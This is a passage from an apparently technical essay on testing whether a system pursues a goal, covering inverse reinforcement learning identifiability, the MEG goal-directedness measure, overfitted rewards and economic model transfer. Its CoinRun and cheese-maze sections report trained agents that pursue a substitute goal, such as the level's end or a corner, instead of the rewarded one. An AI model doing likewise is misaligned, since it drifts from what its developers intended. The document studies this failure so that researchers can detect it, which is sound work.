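In the first maze, 15 matches weren't enough to offset the penalty for searching through 64 exits. Here the observer has nothing left to search, so that penalty doesn't apply to the 15 matches. They provide even more support than they would have in the first maze with the exit named in advance (+1.17), because the model's error rate has already been estimated.

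A single new maze is still a weak test. The goal-based model gets a positive score if the system matches its predictions 13 or more times. A system that turns at random will do this about 13 percent of the time, and one that turns toward the lamp three times out of four will do it about 90 percent of the time.

An observer could instead keep all 64 exits as candidates and update their weights as the new turns come in. If each of the other exits keeps matching half the time, 15 new matches for the leading exit then add only 0.77 nats, because that exit began the new maze with 16 percent of the weight. It ends with 72 percent. Updating the weights also reduces the loss from a poor result, since ten matches would lower the score by 0.45 nats instead of 2.3. This method tests whether the system is heading for any exit on the list, whereas the frozen pick tests one specific claim.

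### Which environments reveal a reward

Suppose that pressing a lever has always delivered food. The same behavior is then best whether the system is rewarded for pressing the lever or for getting food, so we can't tell from its behavior which reward it has until someone disconnects the lever.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how general this problem is. They assume that the system maximizes its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, which makes it choose better actions more often without always choosing the best. If an observer knows the exact policy π, then for any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the reward

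$$r(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

would produce that policy. Here λ is the weight of the bonus, $T$ gives the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. One environment therefore leaves as many free numbers as there are states, even with unlimited data. Intuitively, a reward function can pay more at one step and take it back at the next without changing what is worth doing.

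A second environment with different dynamics helps because the same $r$ has to explain the behavior in both. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch showed in 2021 that two sufficiently different environments can fix the reward up to an added constant. Rolland and colleagues turn their condition into one that an observer can check. With $|S|$ states and actions $a_1,\dots,a_m$, the reward is fixed up to a constant exactly when

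$$\operatorname{rank}A_{12}=2|S|-1,\qquad A_{12}=\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1}&I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_m}&I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix}.$$

There are $2|S|$ unknowns, one value for each state in each of the two environments. The rank is the number of unknowns that the behavior can determine. It can be at most $2|S| - 1$, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the behavior. In a grid with 100 squares, two environments were enough to reach this maximum, one with a 40 percent chance of a random move and the other with a 20 percent chance.

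Some rewards can't be identified from any number of environments. Rolland and colleagues add a wind that pushes the system around the grid and that it cannot influence. The system might like or dislike a north wind for its own sake, but nothing it does could show this. They found that an observer can still predict the system's behavior. Once they had seen it under four different wind distributions, a fifth added no information about the reward, and any reward that fitted the four also gave the best policy under new winds.

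Their generalization theorem makes this precise. Let $A_{123}$ be the corresponding matrix for three environments. Every reward that fits environments 1 and 2 will yield the right policy in environment 3 if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}A_{123}-\operatorname{rank}A_{12}=|S| .$$

The third environment adds $|S|$ unknowns. If the rank also rises by $|S|$, the reward has as much freedom as before, so the observer would learn nothing new about it from behavior in environment 3.

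An environment that satisfies the theorem can't help an observer identify the goal, but it is ideal for testing whether there is one, as long as the old habit would lead to different behavior there. All the rewards consistent with the behavior so far give the same forecast in that environment, so if the forecast is wrong, the observer can't save the goal-based model by switching to another of those rewards. In an environment that doesn't satisfy the theorem, some of them give different forecasts, so a wrong forecast may only mean that the observer fixed the wrong reward before the test.

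*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that even unlimited data from one environment cannot guarantee that the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one after the dynamics or the discount factor change. This holds for each of the three usual assumptions about how a reward produces behavior, even when the assumption is correct: the system always chooses a best action, it follows a rule like Baker and colleagues', or it maximizes reward plus a bonus for varied actions. Changing only the starting state does not cause this problem, because a policy that is best from every state remains best wherever the system starts.

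This result is consistent with that of Rolland and colleagues, who need at least two environments and ask about transfer to a particular third. It is also a worst-case result. Skalse and Abate require exactly the same best policies, and they expect small changes in the dynamics to cause only small errors, though they leave the proof to later work. They note that restricting the reward class can remove the problem. For example, if only a single transition carries a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. The 64 exits are a narrow class of this sort, while a neural network that can assign any reward to any state imposes almost no restriction.

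The rank conditions also make demanding assumptions, since the observer must know each policy, the dynamics and the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies several agents that share a reward but discount the future differently. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, there may be no reward that reproduces the agents' policies, or exactly one, up to a constant, which may be wrong. More agents help, since in the paper's experiments with more than two, only a small set of discount factors could reproduce all the policies.

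### Moving the coin

The best-known example of a new environment separating two goals comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural network agents on varied levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, and rewarded them only for reaching the coin. During training, reaching the coin therefore always meant reaching the end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents usually ignored it and made their way skillfully to the end.

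Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, rather than a capability failure in which the agent dies or gets stuck, because the agent remained skillful. Their formal definition uses the comparison from *Agents and Devices*. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but its behavior there is, on average, more probable under a mixture of goal-based models than under a mixture of device models.

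A success rate alone is hard to interpret in such a test, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. In a later retest, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way still got the coin in 59.13 percent of the levels where it had been moved. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, so the trained agent's success rate is little evidence of even a partial interest in coins. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a similar control by calculating how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident.

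The agent's behavior after the coin is moved is good evidence that the coin was not its goal, but weaker evidence that it had some other goal. Langosco and colleagues found that "move right" described its behavior better than "move to the wall at the end", and a rule such as "press right and jump over whatever is in the way" is close to a device model. A level that ends on the left would be a better test, because an agent trying to reach the end would turn round, while an agent with a habit of moving right would not.

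The agent's behavior in their maze experiment is harder to attribute to a habit. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Each maze had a different layout, and the route to the corner often led away from it at first, so an agent with a fixed preference for going up and right would often get stuck. In another version, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. Its training had not favored color over shape, so an observer could not have predicted which it would follow from any amount of data from the training mazes.

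A few informative levels can change what an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by moving the coin in 2 percent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find it anywhere in the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines when a level distinguishes a substitute goal from the intended one. A level distinguishes them by an amount $C$ if some policy that is best for the substitute falls short on the intended goal by more than $C$, and fails to distinguish them if every policy that is best for the substitute is also best for the intended goal. The paper proves that if distinguishing levels are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the substitute everywhere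 can still be almost optimal. Standard training produced such policies until distinguishing levels made up about 10 percent of the levels in two of the paper's three grid games, and about 1 percent in the third.

The same applies to an observer's log score. If the rival goals disagree in only one level out of a thousand, choosing the wrong one barely affects the cross-validation score. To address the problem in training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary choose the levels, favoring those in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. In their experiments, this search worked much less well when the adversary had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own past performance. It also found fewer distinguishing levels when there were few to begin with, unless the adversary could create new ones. An observer could similarly search for test environments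 in which a goal-based model and a habit-based model make the most different forecasts.

They also tested some agents in one maze with the cheese in 122 different positions, keeping the walls and the starting point fixed. As the share of distinguishing levels in training rose, the agents found the cheese in more of these positions. This suggests that "wants the cheese" and "wants the corner" can be too coarse as descriptions. An agent may go to the cheese when it is in some places and to the corner otherwise, and an observer who tried only one new position would miss this.

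### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* defines an agent by how it would act if its actions had different effects. A goal-based model that fits past behavior may still be wrong about those cases, and testing it in a held-out environment can check its predictions for some of them.

Kenton and colleagues' example of a mouse on ice illustrates such an experiment. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70 percent of the time, because it usually moves the way it chooses and the cheese is usually on the right. If the experimenter reverses the ice, so that the mouse moves opposite to its choice with probability 0.75, choosing left gets the cheese 70 percent of the time. A mouse that wants cheese and has learned about the change should switch to choosing left, even though the cheese is still usually on the right, while a mouse with a habit of choosing right will continue to do so.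 If the experimenter instead makes the ice so slippery that the mouse is equally likely to go either way, both choices get the cheese half the time, and the test can't distinguish the goal from the habit.

Reversing the ice and moving the cheese test different parts of the goal-based model. If the mouse follows the moved cheese but doesn't adjust to the reversed ice, it may be walking toward a smell, which a device model with one more input could describe. If it adjusts to both, the smell explanation no longer works, because the direction of the smell stayed the same when the ice changed.

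The definition also affects when the observer should examine the system's behavior. A finished policy whose inputs show the new layout may adjust at once, but one whose inputs don't show the change may need further training. An observer who wants to test the whole system, including its training, should let it learn in the changed environment and predict the resulting policy.

### Predicting choices between lotteries

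*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) is a large test of transfer across data sets, though it concerns choices without any planning. The researchers collected data from 44 groups of experimental subjects in 14 papers. Each subject stated the certain sum of money they valued as much as a given lottery with two possible prizes. The researchers compared two economic models with two flexible machine-learning methods, a random forest and a kernel regression.

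The economic models resemble goal-based models. Expected utility assumes that people value a lottery by the average usefulness of its prizes, and has one adjustable parameter here. Cumulative prospect theory has four parameters and assumes that people may treat gains and losses differently and distort probabilities. The machine-learning methods are closer to device models because they map the prizes and probabilities directly to a sum of money.

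In tenfold cross-validation within each group, both machine-learning methods had lower errors than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but the margin was small. Prospect theory's average error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

The researchers then fitted each method to one group and tested it on another. They divided each error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted to the new group. This ratio ran from 1.02 at the 5th percentile to 2.62 at the 95th for prospect theory, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest often transferred well, but its worst results were much worse than prospect theory's. The machine-learning methods transferred worse when tuned by cross-validation within the training group than when left at their default settings.

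Andrews and colleagues don't think flexibility alone explains this. Thirty of the groups came from a study in different countries, and 29 of those had judged the same 27 lotteries. When the researchers used only these 30 groups, all the methods transferred about equally well. The machine-learning methods had trouble transferring to new lotteries but not to new groups of people.

A small example from the paper shows why. Suppose the only training observation is that someone values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Both expected utility and a decision tree can fit this perfectly. For a lottery that pays $20 with a 10 percent chance and $10 otherwise, expected utility predicts a little under $11, while the tree predicts $3 again because that is the only value in its training data. In the real data, the random forest did worst when the training lotteries all had the same pair of prizes.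 A simple rule based on the variation in the larger prize predicted that the forest's error would be about 5.5 times that of prospect theory in those cases, compared with 1.4 times in others.

This supports the idea that a model of what people want can carry over to situations where a table of past responses can't, but it doesn't show that the goal made the difference. The economic models also have few parameters and assume smooth relationships between prizes and values, and a formula with those properties but no goal might have transferred just as well. Training on three groups instead of one also narrowed the gap. Still, within-group cross-validation selected the methods with the worse transfer failures, so it is a poor substitute for testing in a new setting.

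### When the system fails the test

A system may fail in a new environment because it lacks the ability to reach its goal there or doesn't know how the environment has changed. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a cafe that has closed. An observer who assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. Similarly, an observer who wrongly thinks a system could have taken some action may infer that the system wanted to avoid that action.

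The observer's account of how the system plans can also be wrong. Steinhardt and Evans simulated inferences about Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it to the last day. After six days of waiting, a model in which she chose optimally, with some random error, assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. Because Alice did care, the reward it inferred, held fixed, would have predicted her behavior badly in other environments. A model that allowed for procrastination never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

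It is fairly easy to check separately whether a system lacks the ability to reach a goal. When researchers moved the coin and the cheese, they could see that their agents still got around obstacles. Some of the test levels used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues had no solution, so they also trained agents entirely on distinguishing levels to see how much reward was realistically available. In the fresh maze, the observer could reward a copy of the system for reaching the lamp and see whether it learns to get there. If the copy can't learn this, the original's failure is weak evidence about its goal.

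The observer has to include possible false beliefs in the forecast. A system that thinks the exit is still in its old place should go there first, then search elsewhere when it finds nothing. A system acting from habit should keep making the old turns. If the observer gives equal prior weight to a version that knows the new layout and one that starts with the old map, including both lowers the goal-based model's log score by at most 0.69 nats compared with using the better version alone. The observer must not add the false belief after the forecast has failed, because with enough beliefs to choose from, any behavior can serve any goal, as in Dennett's example of the lectern.

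These replies weaken the test somewhat, because a single failure no longer rules out a goal. But an excuse that the observer states in advance implies further predictions, such as the search after the empty exit, and those can also fail.

### When a habit passes it

A device model can also transfer to new environments. The rule "turn toward the brighter side" will lead a system to the exit in every maze with a lamp over the exit, and it will predict the same turns as a goal-based model without mentioning a goal. An observer can add more inputs to the rule whenever it fails.

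The observer can try to separate the two by hanging the lamp over a dead end. If the system follows the lamp, the result favors the simple rule. If it goes to the exit, the device model needs another input. Each rule the observer rules out makes the goal-based explanation more plausible, as long as its forecasts keep succeeding. The device model must also make its predictions before the observer revises it. A table that lists a turn for each layout has no entry for a new one, so it can do no better than the coin there. If 15 of the 20 fresh turns match the goal-based model's forecasts, the table scores 2.6 nats below that model.

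If the device model takes the whole layout as input and its rule finds the shortest route to the exit from any starting point, it does the same calculation as the planner, so no new maze will distinguish it from the goal-based model. Any remaining disagreement is about which description to use or how the system works inside. An observer would have to examine the system's internals to settle the second question.

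Steinhardt and Evans raise a different doubt about what predictive success shows. In their example, Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a completely effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. A model that includes a reward for smoking predicts his behavior accurately in a wide range of environments, but they deny that this shows he values smoking. On Dennett's view, such accurate prediction is a strong reason to count the goal as one of Bob's. Someone who wants to know what Bob would endorse needs other evidence, and Steinhardt and Evans mention one possible source, which is the choices people make after they have had time to reflect, take advice and try out the options.

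## When the reward model is flexible enough to fit anything

Unless an observer limits which reward functions are allowed, one will always fit the system's behavior perfectly, because a reward function can simply reward whatever the system did. In practice, many programs for inverse reinforcement learning represent the reward as a neural network, which can assign almost any number to any state, so a good fit may provide very little evidence about whether the system has a goal.

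### Rewards that restate a policy

Take a policy π that always chooses the same action in the same state, and define

$$R_\pi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }a=\pi(s)\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A system that follows π earns the highest possible reward at every step, so π is optimal. This construction works for every such policy in every environment. For example, a robot that drives into a wall all day is optimal under a reward function that rewards driving into the wall.

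A reward of zero everywhere is even simpler and also fits everything. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in an early paper on inverse reinforcement learning (2000) that it makes every policy optimal, since no action is worse than any other. The zero reward is harmless as a forecast, though. Under Baker and colleagues' action rule, a system that values all actions equally chooses each with equal probability, so a goal-based model with zero reward makes the same predictions as a noise model. $R_\pi$ is a more serious problem because, with a high β, it gives every action the system took a probability close to 1.

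Restricting what the reward depends on can help. Suppose the reward depends only on which square the system occupies, and the system walks clockwise round a ring of three squares. Clockwise is the better choice from square 1 only if square 2 is worth more than square 3, counting later rewards. Similarly, it is better from square 2 only if square 3 is worth more than square 1, and from square 3 only if square 1 is worth more than square 2. These conditions can't all be true, so no reward that depends only on the square can make clockwise better than counterclockwise everywhere.

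The same restriction doesn't rule out any path in a maze whose paths branch and never rejoin. Each path ends on a different square, so a reward on that square makes the path optimal. How flexible a reward class is therefore depends on the environment as well as the class.

### Why simplicity does not single out the goal

One might hope to exclude such rewards by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this doesn't work. They divide an explanation of someone's policy into a reward function and a *planner*, which is the rule, rational or not, that converts the reward into actions. Behavior reveals only the combined result, and at least three empty pairs produce any given policy:

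- a planner that follows π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the reward $R_\pi$
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the reward $-R_\pi$

More believable pairs of goal and skill also have opposites that produce the same behavior. A chess player who wants to win and plays well makes the same moves as one who wants to lose but is very bad at losing.

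Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that explains the policy contains enough information to work the policy out, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. Each empty pair consists of the policy and a few extra instructions, so its length is close to the minimum.

A believable pair has to contain more information than an empty one. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to specify how much each such bias distorts each choice. We can't determine this from the policy alone, since people disagree about which choices are mistakes, and the same person may answer differently when the questions come in a different order. Armstrong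 and Mindermann prove their claim about the empty pairs for programming languages they consider reasonable, but they only conjecture that believable pairs are more complex.

Their result limits what an observer can learn about someone's desires, but it matters less for prediction. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so every planner-reward pair that fits it makes the same forecasts, and watching the person in more environments can't distinguish them. Someone studying a mouse has seen only some of its behavior and has to predict the rest. The shortest program that correctly predicts a thirsty mouse in every maze probably includes a search for a route to water. We could call that program a planner and pair it with a reward of zero, but it would still contain the search and make the same forecasts.

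Most goal-based models also fix the planner in advance by assuming that the system tends to choose what serves its goal. This excludes a planner that always does the worst thing. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because no amount of behavior can justify them, and they suggest that people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want. But assuming an ordinary planner does not rule out $R_\pi$, because an ordinary planner can maximize it perfectly.

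### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure of how well a goal predicts a policy. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It starts from a utility function $U$, which plays the part of a reward function. For each level of utility that a system could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so the forecast assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its level of skill. MEG is the lead of the best such forecast over random choice:

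$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t\left(\ln\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\Pi_U$ is the set of the most random policies, $|A|$ is the number of available actions, and the expectation is over the behavior that $\pi$ produces. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the policies in $\Pi_U$ follow a rule much like Baker and colleagues', and choosing one of them amounts to choosing a value of $\beta$.

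In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best forecast gives that choice a probability of 0.8 and has an average log score of −0.50 nats. A 50 percent forecast scores −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. Doubling the utility doesn't change MEG, because halving β compensates for it. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 percent of the time also has an MEG of 0.19, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a minus sign.

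When the observer doesn't know the utility function, MEG is the highest value that any function in the reward class achieves, with no penalty for the size of the class or the complexity of that function. For the 20 turns in the maze with 64 exits, the MEG estimate is 2.6 nats (ln 13.7) whether the observer named the exit in advance or found it by searching. The log Bayes factor, by contrast, is +1.17 when the exit was named in advance and −1.15 when it was found by searching.

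MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. That is reasonable if the observer chose the utility function beforehand and knows the policy exactly. They also describe an average over observed trajectories as an unbiased estimate of MEG. This is true if the forecast is fixed in advance, but choosing β and the utility function to fit the same trajectories makes the estimate too high on average when there is little data.

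"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested its measure, MEG, in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts at the top left and tries to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes pushes it a square further up than intended. The known utility was the environment's reward. For the unknown utility, a small neural network learned a value for each square. The table gives MEG in nats for policies that were optimal for goal regions of different sizes.

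| Squares in the goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With the known utility, MEG mostly falls as the goal gets easier, despite a small rise at the end, because more policies achieve an easy goal and success is weaker evidence of trying. MEG stays high with the unknown utility because the optimal policy goes to the nearest goal squares, and the network can learn a utility that rewards only those. If the network can represent the environment's reward, its best score should never be below the known-utility score, so the 34.3 in the first row probably means that training didn't find the best utility function. MacDermott and colleagues say their algorithm guarantees only a lower bound.

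In another experiment, the system followed the best policy but acted at random some of the time. When it acted at random 10 percent of the time, MEG was 2.4 for the known utility and 26.1 for the unknown one. A likely reason is that the known-utility forecast gives disastrous mistakes a much lower probability than harmless ones, whereas this system made both equally often. The network could fit a utility that penalized the disasters only slightly. If so, much of the higher score comes from fitting the goal to the errors.

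At 90 percent random actions, both scores were close to zero, which is reassuring, but this doesn't test a system that tosses a coin once to pick an action for each square and then always repeats that action there. Such a system is perfectly consistent but has no goal. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, and the class of utility functions is expressive enough, MEG gives every deterministic policy, including this one, the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and avoid it by measuring utility over other variables, such as states. But if those variables leave out what the system is actually pursuing, MEG will be misleadingly low. Because MEG can give any deterministic policy the maximum score when utility depends on actions, they also think it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes.

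"Measuring Goal-Directedness" acknowledges that MEG measures prediction only in the situations a policy currently reaches. Two policies that differ only in their first move may reach different parts of the environment and so receive very different scores. The paper suggests that measuring MEG after changing the environment could separate true goals from those that merely happen to predict well, but it leaves this for future work.

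### Rewards that fit only the demonstrations

Overfitted rewards can look fine until a system starts somewhere new. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *BC-IRL* for several maximum entropy methods of inverse reinforcement learning. In their simplest task, a point must cross a plane to a goal at its center. The methods learned from four demonstrations that together formed an X. A useful reward would rise steadily toward the center from every direction, but these methods learned a high reward along the arms of the X and a low one elsewhere.

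Szot and colleagues then trained policies from scratch on each learned reward, using starting points that didn't overlap with the old ones. With adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the average squared distance from the goal at the end was 0.08 for the old starting points and 0.53 for the new ones, though the results varied widely over only three training runs. With their own method, BC-IRL, the figures were 0.03 and 0.04. BC-IRL trains a policy on the current reward, then adjusts the reward to bring the policy's actions closer to the demonstrated ones. Because the policy explores as it learns, the reward has to guide it from places the demonstrations never reached.

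In a larger task, a simulated robot arm had to move its hand to a target. After 100 demonstrations, policies trained on the AIRL reward reached 96 percent of targets drawn from the original region, and those trained on the BC-IRL reward reached all of them. Szot and colleagues then enlarged the region. The last column shows the results for a device model, which copies the demonstrated actions without inferring a reward.

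| Target region | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | Copied actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly larger | 100% | 96% | 86% |
| Larger | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| Largest | 76% | 34% | 35% |

The AIRL reward transferred much better than the copied actions to the middle region, but no better to the largest one. Cross-validation within the original region would have given little indication of this.

The failures also depend partly on how well the new policy learns. When Szot and colleagues trained the point on the AIRL reward for three times as many steps, its squared distance from the goal fell to 0.08. The reward was already highest close to the center, so a perfect planner would have gone almost to the right place. An observer who forecasts behavior from a learned reward therefore has to state how capable a planner they assume. These tasks were also small, and the results provide little evidence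 about how often newer methods overfit.

More recent evidence on transfer comes from models of human choice. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reviews Andrews and colleagues' results on lotteries alongside a 2019 study of cash payments to families. In that study, models with explicit economic structure gave better policy recommendations for new places than black-box methods did. Liang says it will take more work to establish how general this advantage is.

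### How each standard treats a restated policy

Suppose we make the reward model for the maze as flexible as possible, so that a reward function can reward either a left or a right turn at each of the 20 junctions. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, reward functions, and we give them equal prior weight. At each junction, the system takes the rewarded turn with probability θ, which again has a uniform prior.

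The table shows the goal-based model's lead over the noise model, in nats, for two systems that have no goal. The first goes through the maze once and tosses a coin at every junction. The second goes through ten times and has a usual turn at each junction. It departs from its usual turns twice on each trip, and once at each junction over the ten trips. Cross-validation leaves out single turns for the first system and whole trips for the second, and averages over all the reward functions.

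| Standard | Coin, one trip | Habit, ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit to the same turns | +13.9 | +73.6 |
| Log Bayes factor | 0 | +57.5 |
| Cross-validation | 0 | +73.6 |
| One trip through a new maze | 0 | 0 |

The goal-based model fits the coin's turns perfectly, because one reward function rewards exactly those turns. The marginal likelihood removes this advantage completely. The reward class covers all 1,048,576 sequences evenly, so averaging over it gives each sequence the same probability as the noise model does. An observer who allows a system any goal therefore predicts its behavior no better than chance.

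But the Occam penalty depends on how widely the prior spreads over behaviors, and more trips by a regular system add little to it. The 1,048,576 reward functions can never add more than 13.9 nats to the penalty, and averaging over θ brings the total for the ten trips to 16.1 nats. The evidence from those trips far exceeds this penalty, so the observer ends up with overwhelming support for a "goal" that is only a list of habits. Half the posterior probability belongs to the opposite reward function, which rewards the turn that the system hardly ever takes. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of opposites. A prior that rules out θ below ½ removes it, but the support for a goal remains.

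An observer can also weaken the penalty by using the coin's turns to choose the prior. If the observer gives all the prior weight to the reward function that matches those turns, the Bayes factor becomes 49,932 to 1 in favor of a goal. Tuning a neural network to raise its marginal likelihood also fits the prior to the data, though less blatantly.

Cross-validation handles the coin well. For each held-out turn, two reward functions match the other 19 turns perfectly but disagree about the missing one. If each fold picks one of them at random instead of averaging, the total score is on average 17 nats worse than the noise model's. But the habit easily passes cross-validation, because the other nine trips show which way the system usually turns at every junction.

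The old rewards apply only to junctions that don't exist in the new maze, so they give no predictions there and the lead disappears. A neural network will usually assign some value to a new square, so its predictions may be confidently wrong and score worse than a coin flip. But new environments don't expose every empty reward, because a reward for turning right applies in every maze, just as a habit of turning right does.

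A device model that stores a usual turn for each junction would have the same scores as the flexible goal-based model throughout the table, because the two models assign the same probabilities. Comparing a flexible goal-based model with an equally flexible device model therefore shows, even without a new environment, that calling the stored turns rewards adds nothing.

### Fitting the reward class to random behavior

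An observer can find out how easily a reward class fits before collecting any data:

1. Generate many random policies in the same environment, and give each as many steps as the real system will have.
2. Run the complete fitting procedure on every one, including any search over priors, features or network settings.
3. Record the best fit for each.
4. Later, see where the real system's fit falls among them.

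The random policies should include some that pick a new random action at every step and others that pick a random action once for each state and repeat it whenever they return to that state. Otherwise the check will miss reward classes that can fit a habit as if it were a goal.

For the 64 exits, we can do the first kind by hand. A coin matches any particular exit at 15 or more of the 20 junctions with probability 0.0207. If the directions to different exits are independent, the chance that it matches at least one of them that well is

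$$1-(1-0.0207)^{64}=0.74 .$$

If coin flips decided the turns, the best of the 64 exits would match 15.1 turns on average. The 15 matches that looked like a system heading for an exit with a few mistakes are therefore typical of coin flips.

| Exits on the list | Chance that a coin matches one at 15 or more junctions | At 18 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 8% | 0.08% |
| 64 | 74% | 1.3% |
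| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 18% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 87% |

With 64 exits, 18 matches would be hard to attribute to luck, which agrees with the Bayes factor of 4.4 for that result, but with 10,000 exits they would be unremarkable. If the observer, like MEG, also counts exits that the system avoids, the 74 percent rises to 93 percent.

The formula overstates the chance of a lucky match because it treats exits as independent. In a real maze, two exits at the end of the same corridor share almost all their turns, so the second adds little to that chance. The simulation accounts for this automatically.

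Passing the check doesn't establish a goal, since a system that always turns right can still behave by coincidence as if it were seeking an exit. Random policies may also differ from real behavior in irrelevant ways. In Xu and Rivera's experiments, for example, the random policies more often stayed in the same state forever. A more demanding check would be to generate random habits about as regular as the system's own behavior and test whether the reward class fits them equally well.

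### Scoring a theory by what it rules out

Economists have developed this kind of check into formal measures. In 1991 Reinhard Selten proposed scoring a theory by the share of observations it predicts correctly minus the share of possible outcomes it allows, which he called its area. Suppose the theory is that a system will match an exit at at least 15 of the 20 junctions. The observed turns agree with it, so the success rate is 1. With one exit named in advance, the area is 0.02 and the score is 0.98. With 64 independent exits, the area is about 0.74 and the score is 0.26. If the reward can favor any turn at any junction, the area is 1 and the score is 0.

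Liang points out two difficulties with Selten's measure. It is often hard to work out exactly which data a theory allows. And a theory that allows half of all outcomes because they follow a clear pattern gets the same area as one that allows an arbitrary half.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure approximate fit instead. They generate random data sets that satisfy some background assumptions, such as that people prefer more money to less, and fit the model to each. The model's *restrictiveness* is its average error on these data sets as a fraction of a naive model's error. A score of 0 means that the model can fit anything, and 1 means that it fits random data no better than the naive model does. *Completeness* measures performance on real data:

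$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{naive model's error}-\text{model's error}}{\text{naive model's error}-\text{lowest achievable error}} .$$

They applied both measures to three versions of prospect theory and to expected utility, using the values people put on 25 lotteries. The naive model valued each lottery at its average payout.

| Model | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, three parameters | 0.95 | 0.29 |
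| Prospect theory, probability distortions only | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Prospect theory, one distortion parameter and curved value of money | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Expected utility, one parameter | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The three-parameter version fits the real data very well, but it also removed 71 percent of the naive model's error on random data. The version with only probability distortions is almost as complete and rules out much more. It also does better than the third model on both measures with the same number of parameters, so counting parameters would not reveal the difference. Fudenberg and colleagues note that cross-validation doesn't address the problem of flexibility, since it tends to favor more flexible models as the data grow.

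Restrictiveness depends on which data the analyst considers possible. The three-parameter version's score ranged from 0.17 to 0.41 under small changes to the distribution of random data. Restrictiveness also depends on the task, and the score rose to 0.50 for lotteries with three prizes. An observer who explains behavior with goals therefore has reason to run the check in each environment where they plan to test the system.

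We can do a similar calculation for the maze, using the log score to measure error and keeping θ at ½ or above. Restrictiveness is 0.98 for one named exit, about 0.79 for 64 exits, and 0 for rewards that can fit any sequence of turns. The best of the 64 exits removes 19 percent of the noise model's error on the observed turns, compared with an average of 21 percent when coin flips determine the turns.

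Fudenberg and colleagues leave it to the analyst to decide how to weigh completeness against restrictiveness. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, combines fit and flexibility in one number by treating each model as a code for describing data. The description length in nats is

$$-\ln p(D\mid\hat\theta_D)+\ln\sum_{D'}p(D'\mid\hat\theta_{D'}),$$

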